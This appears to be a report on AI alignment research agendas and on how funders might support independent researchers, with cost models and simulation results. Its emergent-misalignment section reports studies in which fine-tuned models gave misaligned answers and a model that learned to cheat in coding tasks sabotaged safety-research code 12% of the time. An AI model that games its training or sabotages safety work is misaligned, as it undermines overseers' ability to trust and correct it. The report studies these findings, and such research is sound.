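Other researchers were exploring the same area as Turner's group. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had published steering vectors in 2022, which they found by a slower method that used optimisation. A Harvard group posted a closely related method in June 2023, a month after the GPT-2 result, and used it to raise a model's truthfulness score from 32.5% to 65.1%. Two groups rarely publish such similar methods within a month of each other unless the idea is easy to find, so the companies would probably have had steering by the end of 2023 even without Turner's work.

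The idea reached Anthropic through Nina Rimsky, a MATS scholar, and her mentor Evan Hubinger, who worked there. Rimsky made steering more reliable by averaging over many contrasting pairs instead of using one. She published the result with Hubinger and Turner in December 2023 and later worked at Anthropic. In another MATS project, supervised by Neel Nanda, Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction largely controlled whether a chat model refused a harmful request. This was true of 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

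Arditi then co-wrote *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), which came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Given a description of a trait such as sycophancy, the method automatically finds a matching direction. The researchers trained models on flawed data and measured how far each one moved along a trait's direction. That shift correlated with how strongly the model then showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. They could also limit how much of an unwanted trait a model acquired by adding the trait's vector during training, which put less pressure on the model to learn the trait itself.

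The fellows contributed a more general method and a new use for it, working with openly available models of only seven or eight billion parameters. Their work is usually described as a lab scaling up an outside idea, but the scaling happened separately. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to the model's awareness of being tested and checked whether the model then behaved worse.

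Turner had meanwhile moved to Google DeepMind, where his team trained steering vectors for Gemini. The method worked at that scale, raising one version's scores on TruthfulQA by more than 10%. With the next version, simple prompting had improved so much that the vectors no longer beat it, and the team ended the project.

Arb Research estimates that 20 to 100 people worked on activation engineering in 2025, with funding from Coefficient Giving and Anthropic. One of its founders, Gavin Leech, co-authored *Activation Addition*, so Arb is not entirely impartial about this agenda.

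### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly in general. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending harmful acts or saying that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

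When the training examples had the user ask for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared, so the insecure code alone did not cause it. This suggests that the model was learning something about the kind of character who would secretly plant a flaw.

Jan Betley and Owain Evans worked at Truthful AI, a small non-profit in Berkeley. Their co-authors came from universities, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Arb Research, Coefficient Giving funded the agenda with over $1 million. The team found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training.

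Nobody on the team had set out to find an untried approach to misalignment, so the maverick rule doesn't describe how they reached their result. They still had to notice an odd result and drop what they were doing to investigate it. They also depended on OpenAI, which sold the fine-tuning service that let them retrain one of its best models without access to its internals.

OpenAI responded within four months. Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after the harmful training. One feature, which they linked to a "toxic persona", had the strongest influence on the misaligned answers. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore the model. Only OpenAI could do this work on GPT-4o, and the work relied on sparse autoencoders, which DeepMind had just made a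 lower priority.

Outsiders were refining the result in the same month. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, in a MATS project supervised by Nanda, produced the effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, where earlier work on open models had used 32 billion. Their misaligned models also gave coherent answers 99% of the time, up from 67%. This work was exploitation, because smaller models and more coherent answers made the effect easier to study.

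OpenAI might not have found emergent misalignment soon on its own, though the experiment was easy and the company had every tool it needed. Before publication, the team that discovered it had asked other researchers what they expected, and most found the result very surprising. Even an easy experiment may go untried for a long time if nobody expects it to be interesting.

In later work at Anthropic, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) let a model learn to cheat in some of the coding environments that Anthropic uses for real training. The model became more broadly misaligned, and when asked to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. A company that trains models in such environments would probably have noticed something like this on its own eventually, but the Anthropic team was looking for it partly because of what Betley's group had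 found. Monte MacDiarmid, the first author, had been one of Turner's co-authors on activation steering before he joined the company.

Of the five agendas, emergent misalignment comes closest to the common picture. By November 2025, nine months after the first paper, Arb Research had listed 17 outputs on the topic and estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on it.

### Singular learning theory

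Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from the late 1990s. It deals with models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. Its central formula describes how strongly a Bayesian learner prefers one kind of solution over another. A lower value of F is better:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

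Here n is the number of training examples and L is the solution's average error. The learning coefficient, λ, measures the solution's effective complexity, and it is low when many parameters can change without increasing the error.

Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.52 and a λ of 20, and a complicated one has an error of 0.50 and a λ of 30. With 1,000 examples, F is about 658 for the simple solution and 707 for the complicated one, so learning favors the simple one. With 10,000 examples, F is about 5,384 for the simple solution and 5,276 for the complicated one, so learning favors the complicated one. The switch happens abruptly, at around 4,200 examples. If real training also goes through such switches, researchers might be able to detect when a dangerous ability or goal forms.

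Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, saw the connection with alignment and began working on it with students and a few newcomers to the field. Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel set out the programme in 2023 under the name developmental interpretability and founded the non-profit Timaeus that autumn. Timaeus started with about $145,000 raised through Manifund.

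In 2024, Hoogland, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tracked the learning coefficient while training a language model with about three million parameters. They divided the training into five stages, which matched changes in what the model had learned, from common word pairs to copying patterns from earlier in the text. The model was tiny, though, and other researchers had already discovered some of these changes by other methods.

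Joar Skalse, then at Oxford, published the best-known criticism. He argued that the theory explains why a learner prefers simple solutions, but not why the solutions that count as simple should work well on new data. Another objection is that companies train models by gradient descent, which makes small successive corrections and may not behave like a Bayesian learner.

The companies seem to have taken up little of this agenda. Arb Research lists its funders as Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds, all philanthropic. Judging by their titles, none of the company outputs Arb lists uses the theory. The companies may have unpublished work that does, but there is no public sign of it.

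Ideas also passed from labs to outsiders, as researchers with an unusual theory looked for questions that labs already cared about. One of the first papers from Murfet's group applied the theory to Anthropic's toy model of superposition. More recently, Timaeus has worked on data attribution, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples. Anthropic had published a large study of that problem in 2023, on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

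The companies could have found the theory without Timaeus, in a 2009 textbook, but they needed a reason to think it was worth the effort. Murfet and his colleagues explored by importing a developed theory from another subject, much as PIBBSS hopes its fellows will do, and they have also done nearly all the work of exploiting it.

### Natural abstractions

In about 2020, John Wentworth began writing about the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds settle on the same basic concepts. If this is true, a researcher could hope to find a concept like "human" or "tree" inside an AI system and use it to say what the system should do. Wentworth worked independently and lived partly on grants, including $35,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021 to develop tools for testing the hypothesis.

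The main results are theorems about "natural latents", several of them joint work with David Lorell. A natural latent is a hidden quantity that meets two conditions. For example, the unknown bias of a coin flipped 2,000 times meets both, at least approximately. First, once you know the bias, you can learn nothing more about the second 1,000 flips from the first 1,000. Second, either half of the flips is enough by itself to estimate the bias, usually to within about three percentage points.

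Suppose two minds, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations but use different concepts. Alice's concept meets the first condition, which means that once its value is known, the two sets are independent. Bob's meets the second, which means that either set alone reveals its value. So given the value of Alice's concept, two independent sets each reveal the value of Bob's. This is possible only if Bob's value is then constant, so Alice's concept must determine Bob's.

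The argument also works when the conditions hold only roughly. Let δ be the information that the two sets still share once Alice's concept is known, and let ε be the most uncertainty that either set leaves about Bob's. Then

H(Bob's concept | Alice's concept) ≤ δ + 2ε

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. If δ is 0.02 and ε is 0.01, at most 0.04 bits remain, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. So two minds whose concepts meet both conditions can translate between them almost perfectly.

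The theorem does not show that real AI systems use concepts of this kind. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the agenda in 2023 and complained that its theorems fell well short of its main claims and that there had been hardly any experiments. The best-known experimental evidence came from outside the agenda, from the MIT academics Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola. Their 2024 paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared 78 vision models and found that those that could handle more tasks also tended to match each other more closely in which images they represented as similar.

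Arb Research estimates that between one and ten people worked on natural abstractions in 2025, and names no funder. None of the company outputs it lists appears to build on the theory. Lack of awareness probably doesn't explain this, since Jenner, who helped write the 2023 critique, is now among the safety researchers that the review lists at Google DeepMind.

Wentworth explored the idea, and he and a few others have been working through its consequences for more than five years. No lab has taken it up, so nobody can say whether one would have found it anyway. The lack of uptake is consistent with the theory being mistaken, being right but not ready to use, or being useful only for systems more advanced than those the companies train now.

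### What became of the small agendas of 2023

Arb Research's 2025 review is the third in an annual series that began in late 2023. The first and third editions give rough staff estimates for the five agendas.

| Agenda | People, 2023 | People, 2025 | Funders listed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | No separate entry | 50–100 | Frontier labs, philanthropic funds and others |
| Activation steering | 15–20 | 20–100 | Coefficient Giving, Anthropic |
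| Emergent misalignment | Not yet discovered | 10–50 | Coefficient Giving |
| Singular learning theory | 10 | 10–50 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |
| Natural abstractions | 2 | 1–10 | None listed |

The 2025 ranges are so wide that steering, singular learning theory and natural abstractions may not have grown. The 2025 entry for singular learning theory also covers other research on how models develop during training.

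The sample here is every entry in the 2023 edition with an estimated staff of five or fewer, so that it isn't limited to agendas that succeeded. There are 20, nearly all run by individuals or small groups outside the companies. The sorting below is this report's own, not Arb Research's. An agenda counts as surviving if the 2025 edition has an entry with the same name, or with the same lead researcher and aim. It counts as merged if a broader entry covers its aim and either names it or lists its people.

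By that rule, six of the 20 survived, including natural abstractions and Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents. Five had merged into broader entries, and one appeared only in a list of projects with no public output that year. The other eight were absent, including a theory of the boundaries between agents and their surroundings, and work on how to stop an AI system from making its own predictions come true.

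Three of the 20 ended up in entries that list an AI company among their funders. One is mild optimisation, which means building systems that aim for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. Its estimated staff grew from two to between 10 and 50, and Google DeepMind is its only named funder. DeepMind may have got the idea from the people working on it in 2023, but its own researchers could also have reached it separately.

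The other clear case of growth happened largely outside the frontier labs. In 2023, about six people in total were working on two plans for AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. The two plans were later merged into one entry with 10 to 100 people, whose work is funded by philanthropists, a Canadian research institute and ARIA, a British government research agency.

These counts depend on how the reviewers drew their categories. The reviewers say that the 2025 agendas are "less charisma-based", so a heading named after one person's programme was less likely to last even if the work did. For instance, shard theory counts as gone, although the maze experiments it inspired led to activation steering. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from about 200, partly because Arb Research searched more thoroughly, so an agenda that seems new in 2025 may have been missed in 2023.

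Company agendas disappear too. In late 2023 the reviewers estimated that 30 people were working on OpenAI's Superalignment programme, which OpenAI dissolved in May 2024. In 2025 they put half of FAIR, Meta's long-standing research lab, in a "graveyard" of inactive projects.

New agendas came from both inside and outside the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI provide most of the funding for work on model specifications, which are written accounts of how a model should behave. Representation geometry, which studies the shapes that concepts form inside a model, is mostly the work of academics and small non-profits.

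### Does the one-way picture hold?

Alignment agendas have not generally started with independent researchers before lab safety teams took them up. Emergent misalignment fits that pattern reasonably well, and activation steering fits it in part. Sparse autoencoders started from a lab's question, and labs did not take up the other two agendas. Over two years, most small outside agendas disappeared, merged or stayed small.

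This picture also misses how often ideas reached the companies because researchers took jobs there. Cunningham, Rimsky, MacDiarmid and Turner each worked on one of these ideas outside the companies and then joined one. Sorting papers by employer would show an outside discovery followed by lab refinement, though in some cases the same person did both. Fellowships also connected outside and company research. Their scholars worked on other people's ideas, often with a company mentor, and produced some of the most useful improvements.

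The companies' clearest advantage was access to their own largest models. Outsiders also refined existing ideas, and the companies also raised new questions. The outsiders sometimes advanced the work by only a few months, because other groups were already close. Emergent misalignment is the best candidate for a larger gain, but a lab might have run into the problem within a year or two anyway. The corrected landscape model gives no sign that mavericks make followers more productive. These histories can't settle whether they do in alignment, because nobody can know how 2025 would have gone without Betley's paper.

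The ideas that labs took up all produced a visible effect on an existing model within weeks or months, such as a readable feature, a changed answer or a spoiled chatbot. Singular learning theory and natural abstractions take more time and more mathematics to produce such results. Five cases are too few to confirm this pattern, but it fits the pressure inside companies to show quick results. If the pattern holds, uptake by labs reflects how quickly an idea can be tested at least as much as how important it is, and a funder who judged independent researchers by uptake would be adopting the labs' preferences.

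## Do the models justify funding independents to explore?

Not by themselves. A funder who pays independents because research communities need mavericks is relying on several claims at once, and most of them are about real alignment researchers. The argument has five premises:

1. Alignment is a problem on which exploration pays.
2. Too few people explore it at present.
3. Independents explore more than the other people the same money could support.
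4. Their discoveries reach people who can develop them.
5. Grants produce this exploratory behaviour.

The argument fails if any of these five premises is false. Somebody who is 80% confident in each, and treats them as statistically independent, should be only about 33% confident that all five are true. That may still be enough to justify a small grant. But confidence that exploration is valuable can't make up for doubt about whether independents explore.

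### What a simulation can settle

Landscape models bear mainly on whether exploration helps. A modeller can change the shape of the landscape and see when explorers are useful. In the corrected and later models, they are useful only under particular conditions. No simulation can show whether alignment meets those conditions, so a funder has to judge, for example, whether the field has many dead ends and whether its good approaches take years to exhaust.

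Thoma's model is also relevant to whether discoveries reach people who can develop them. Mixed groups of explorers and extractors clearly did best only when agents could see and move at least three patches. Thoma used the same radius for seeing and moving, but noted that the two could differ.

In alignment they probably do. A company researcher can read a new forum post in an hour, but may need a manager's approval and several months to change topic. An independent can change topic tomorrow, but can't see the company's unpublished work. Thoma didn't simulate agents like these. If lab researchers can read about a discovery but can't change topic to pursue it, funding more discoveries may not help them much.

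Only data can settle the other three premises. Someone would have to count the people who explore to find out whether there are too few. An analyst would have to compare independents' choices of topic with those of similar researchers in other jobs to find out whether independents explore more. A funder could find out whether grants produce exploration by following the applicants who narrowly missed one, as the evaluators of the NIH's Pioneer Award did with its unsuccessful finalists.

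### What the 2009 model leaves out

The original maverick model is a poor guide to spending because research in it is free. It can't show whether to fund ten cheap researchers or three expensive ones, and Weisberg and Muldoon admitted they couldn't say what the best balance of mavericks and followers would be. An independent often costs less than an employee, which strengthens the case for funding independents, but only if they are mavericks.

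Experiments in the model also never fail, so it can't help a funder decide when to pay someone to repeat a failed experiment. The model keeps significance fixed, but an alignment method can lose its value when the next AI model arrives, as steering vectors did at Google DeepMind. A funder who pays for two years of exploration may get a good answer to a question that no longer matters. New discoveries can also make other work more valuable, as the discovery of emergent misalignment did for research on why narrow training changes a model's general behaviour.

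For a funder, the model's most important omission is exploitation, the work of developing ideas that have already been found. Suppose alignment already has 30 promising ideas and enough people to develop only ten. Another idea would be worth little until more people were free to work on it. The model can't represent that shortage, so a funder can't use it to decide how to divide money between finding ideas and developing them.

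Weisberg and Muldoon also distinguish the problems their model describes from races towards a single answer, such as the structure of DNA, where a second discovery adds little. If one good technique would solve alignment, the earlier models by Kitcher and Strevens, which need no mavericks, may fit better. If alignment needs many partial methods that work together, it looks more like Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape.

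### When a funder chooses who continues

In the models covered so far, scientists decide for themselves what to work on and never run out of money. *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (Avin 2017) adds a central funder. Each project lasts two to seven years. When it ends, the model adds its significance to a running total, and the researcher applies for a new grant to work nearby on the landscape. New applicants, placed at random on the landscape, compete for the same money. Anyone who doesn't get a grant leaves the simulation.

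Avin compared several ways of choosing which proposals to fund. Under peer review, the funder can judge only proposals that are at most two patches away from work somebody has already started, so it rejects the rest and picks the most significant of those it can judge. Under a lottery, it picks at random. A very conservative funder renews every old grant and admits nobody new. For comparison, Avin included an all-knowing funder that always picks the most significant proposals.

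The significance of a project can change in this model. Finishing a project uses up its patch, and in some simulations a major discovery also makes similar projects less significant and creates a new hill elsewhere.

Over 50 simulated years, the lottery did much better than peer review on large landscapes. Avin also tried a mixture called "triage", which awards half the grants by peer review and the other half by lottery among proposals that reviewers can't judge. On a grid of 150 by 150 patches, the lottery beat peer review when reviewers could see two or three patches away. Triage still had an advantage over peer review when reviewers could see four or five patches away.

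How far real reviewers can see therefore matters a lot. Avin relied on a 2016 study by Boudreau and colleagues, who found that research proposals scored best when about half of their key terms were new to the literature, and that scores fell sharply above 70%. Avin inferred that neighbouring patches share 50% to 70% of their content and patches two steps apart share 25% to 50%.

Avin gives 6% to 25% for patches three steps apart, which would make such proposals almost impossible to fund. But multiplying the one-step figures a third time gives about 13% to 34%. A proposal three steps away could therefore be just under the 70% limit, and real reviewers may see a little further than Avin assumed. The result still holds, because the lottery was ahead even when reviewers could see three patches.

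Avin's explanation is that mavericks matter more when the landscape is larger relative to the community. The simulations don't isolate this effect, though, because Avin increased the number of researchers in proportion to the landscape. He also ran only five simulations per funding method for each comparison of total significance.

The model justifies reserving some money for proposals too unfamiliar for reviewers to judge, but not preferring applicants who have no employer. All of Avin's researchers follow the same rule, which is to climb to the best neighbouring patch. An applicant counts as a maverick only because the proposal is unfamiliar to reviewers, and such a proposal could come from a lone researcher, a university or a non-profit.

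A real lottery might also produce less variety than the one in Avin's model, where new applicants start at random points on the landscape. Avin accepts that this is unrealistic. If 70 of a fund's 100 applicants proposed work on the same three agendas, a lottery would on average give those agendas 70% of its grants. To spread the money more widely, the fund would have to attract different applicants or limit the number of grants per agenda.

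The researchers in Avin's model are also equally able and finish every project, so the lottery never picks someone who can't do the work. Avin describes a dispute about the risk of funding such people. In 1962, Michael Polanyi defended peer review because it keeps out cranks, even if it occasionally rejects an original project that deserved support. Donald Gillies argues that losing those rare projects does more harm than funding some bad ones. A fund could reduce the risk by checking applicants' competence first and holding the lottery among those who pass.

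Choosing whom to fund on merit can cause a different problem. Holman and Bruner use a formal model and the history of medicine to argue that industry money can bias a field without corrupting any individual, if researchers use different methods and the field rewards merit. They warn that independent funding can make the bias worse unless it comes with further restrictions. In alignment, this might happen if company fellowships had helped people working on the companies' preferred topics publish more, and a charity then favoured applicants with the most publications.

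### Does the field explore too little?

Many alignment researchers seemed to think so in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported on a survey of about 125 of them by AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. They generally disagreed that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) arrived. They also disagreed that existing research covered the range of plausible approaches well.

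Nearly all the respondents came through a post on LessWrong, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. AE Studio offered to donate $40 for each eligible response. The donations it lists total $3,720, enough for 93 responses, so fewer than 125 respondents may have been eligible.

Their own preferences were less adventurous. They were most excited about interpretability and evaluations, and least excited about theoretical approaches. Berg and colleagues suspect that people like the first two because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. AE Studio says it is particularly interested in neglected approaches, so it had a reason to read the results this way. But the respondents predicted one another's preferences accurately, so they probably knew which topics were popular.

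The belief that coverage is poor doesn't show that the field has too few explorers, because it might just have too few people. Respondents also rated a statement about coverage without having to say what they would give up to improve it. Someone could want more approaches in principle and still prefer that the next million dollars go to interpretability.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research non-profit FAR.AI published in 2024, gives more of the reasoning behind such views. Its author interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. None of the standard questions was about exploration, but one was whether the field had made any big mistakes. Four people mentioned too little independent thought, eight said the field was too insular, and nine criticised its reliance on abstract theoretical arguments.

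These are minimum figures, because the author didn't ask everyone about every theme. They also don't represent the whole field. The author looked for senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds who were easy to reach. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, although several interviewees criticised it.

Not all of the complaints support giving grants to independents. Someone worried about herd behaviour might welcome such grants, but Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the interviewees, doubted that Wentworth's research or parts of singular learning theory would help with safety. He might accept that the field explores too little and still object to paying for more theory. Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical work on the grounds that researchers then had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. By the time of his interview, he thought the best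 work was all empirical.

Both sources describe the field as it was more than two years ago. By July 2024, the three largest labs had published almost nothing on control or model organisms, but companies have since started working on both. Respondents today might think coverage has improved, or see the same crowding around newer topics.

### What a million dollars buys

Suppose exploration does pay and the field has too little of it. A funder still has to compare independents with other people who might find new ideas. One simple way to do this is

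value per dollar = (chance of a useful new idea × chance of uptake × V) / cost

where V is the value of a useful idea that another group takes up. In this invented example, each person works for one year:

| | Cost | Chance of a useful new idea | Chance of uptake | Value per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | $100,000 | 2% | 20% | 0.04V |
| Member of a non-profit team | $300,000 | 3% | 60% | 0.06V |

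A million dollars pays for ten independents, who produce an average of 0.2 useful ideas, or for just over three team members, who produce 0.1. The team is still the better buy because other groups adopt three times as large a share of its ideas. The example assumes that colleagues help test an idea, explain it and bring it to the attention of people elsewhere.

Independents break even with the team if their uptake rises to 30%. They also break even if they have a 3% chance of a useful idea, cost about $67,000 each, or produce ideas worth 1.5 times as much as the team's. Paying for help with uptake could be a good investment. If an editor or a part-time collaborator raised uptake from 20% to 40%, the funder could spend up to about $33,000 more per independent before the team became better value.

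All these figures are guesses, and a funder would struggle to replace them with measurements. To have an 80% chance of telling a 2% success rate from a 3% one at the usual 5% significance level, the funder would need records of about 3,800 grants of each kind. McAleese's 2025 estimate for the whole technical field was only about 600 full-time equivalents. Uptake is also hard to measure, because a funder would need many useful ideas to compare how often other groups adopted them.

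The formula also treats each idea as new to the field. The expected value falls to 0.02V if the ten independents unknowingly work in pairs on the same ideas and the second person in each pair adds nothing, or if half of their ideas would have come from somebody else at about the same time. This is a realistic worry, since two groups published similar steering methods within a month of each other in 2023. The team's figure needs the same correction, though a team that talks to more people may discover duplicate work sooner.

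Finally, V may not be the same for both groups. Labs seem to take up ideas that show quick results, while a slow mathematical theory might be worth far more if it eventually worked. A funder could reasonably accept lower uptake for such a theory, but would need an argument for its unusual value, because a wrong theory would probably have low uptake too.

### Many small bets, or a few theories together?

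People who favour many small grants usually believe that nobody knows which approach will work. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, has argued that the field needs far more conceptual approaches. If each untried approach has a small, separate chance of success, backing 50 is more likely to produce a success than backing five, as long as the smaller budgets don't reduce each one's chance too much.

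Leventov disagrees in *For alignment we should simultaneously use multiple theories*. He thinks human values are too complex for any single mathematical theory to capture, so it is a mistake to search for the one that will solve alignment. He wants researchers to apply several imperfect theories to the same AI system instead. One theory might capture 90% of what matters, a second might raise the total to 95%, and a third to 97%. He made up these percentages to show how theories can cover one another's gaps.

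Assuming time is short, Leventov would concentrate on at most five to seven existing theories. He would choose those with sound mathematics and evidence, support from a lab or an influential researcher, and some prospect of becoming usable software. He would also like the companies to coordinate so they don't all choose the same one.

His advice assumes that the existing theories don't all miss the same thing. That is questionable if the field chooses theories partly because labs or famous researchers already support them. People who read the same papers and hire one another's students may also share blind spots. If five theories together cover 97% of what matters, a sixth similar theory may add almost nothing, while a very different one might cover part of the remaining 3%.

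Leventov is also writing about theories of human thought and values, which are only part of alignment research. Neither emergent misalignment nor sparse autoencoders began as a theory of what an AI system should value, so a limit of seven such theories wouldn't rule out small grants for experiments or tools.

His objection still holds when the field is short of work developing ideas. In the invented comparison, independents produce more ideas, but the team gets more ideas adopted. If the field already has plenty of half-developed theories, combining and testing them is probably worth more than starting another 50. However, combining them better won't fix a flaw that they all share.

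An independent could also follow Leventov's plan by working within one of his chosen theories or testing whether two of them agree. That might be useful, but it would be exploitation or a modest extension of known work, so the case for mavericks wouldn't support funding it.

### Other ways to buy exploration

Longer grants are the simplest alternative because they change what independents can do without changing whom the funder supports. At $100,000 a year, a two-year grant costs $200,000. If uptake stays the same, it beats two separate one-year grants only if the chance of a useful idea over the two years is more than 4%. That is plausible for a question that takes a year to understand. The HHMI results suggest that secure funding can help, although HHMI chose unusually strong scientists. But with two-year grants, the same budget supports half as many people.

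A funder could test whether the length of a grant affects how crowded a topic researchers choose. It could take 60 applicants it considers about equally good, randomly assign 30 to six-month grants and 30 to two-year grants, and record how crowded their chosen topics are. Sixty people would be far too few to compare rates of useful ideas, but they might be enough to detect a large difference in choice of topic. Avin's model can't test whether a grant's terms change behaviour, because its researchers follow the same rule under every funder.

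Money for computing is easy to add to a grant. Adding $20,000 to a $100,000 grant raises its cost by a fifth, so it has to raise the chance of a useful, adopted idea by at least a fifth to be worthwhile. It might do much more than that for someone who can't otherwise run an experiment, but nothing for someone working on theory. A funder can't provide access to a company's private models unless the company agrees. Such access may also draw independents towards questions the company already cares about, which would raise uptake but reduce exploration.

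Fellowships could support more mentors with unusual agendas. MATS's summer 2026 stipend and computing budget came to $27,000 per scholar, so two scholars would cost $54,000 before housing, staff and the mentor's time. The scholars would mostly follow their mentor, but few other researchers do. They would also meet other researchers, which might help the agenda spread.

The difficulty is choosing the mentors. A programme could borrow from Avin's triage by filling most mentor places according to its advisors' average scores. It could draw the rest by lot from competent applicants on whom the advisors sharply disagree, which would give those applicants a chance that doesn't depend on the organisers' taste. Some of the mentors chosen by lot would turn out to be wrong, and their scholars might have learned more elsewhere.

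Small organisations may be better value than the example suggests. The $300,000 start-up budget suggested in the MATS discussion works out at about $133,000 per person-year. If a team could work at that cost, and still had a 3% chance of a useful idea and 60% uptake, it would yield 0.135V per million dollars, more than three times the figure for independents. The real cost may be higher, though, because new organisations also need managers and time to hire. Once an organisation has staff to pay, it may also become as cautious as an independent whose grant is about to end.

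Giving lab researchers protected time to explore would put explorers closest to the people who can develop their ideas. Five researchers who each spend one day a week on untried questions would provide as much exploratory time as one full-time maverick. Labs should also find it easier to take up their ideas, because these researchers already know the lab's models and staff.

But a charity can't easily fund this time. The companies can afford it, and a donation might only replace money they would have spent anyway. They could also take the time back before a release, much as OpenAI reportedly failed to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

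A charity could instead pay for lab researchers to take leave and work elsewhere. At the salaries Anthropic advertised in October 2026, six months' pay would be at least $175,000. If the leave had a 2% chance of producing a useful idea, uptake would have to be about 53% to match the non-profit team in the example. A researcher who returned to the lab afterwards might achieve that rate if the company let them continue the work.
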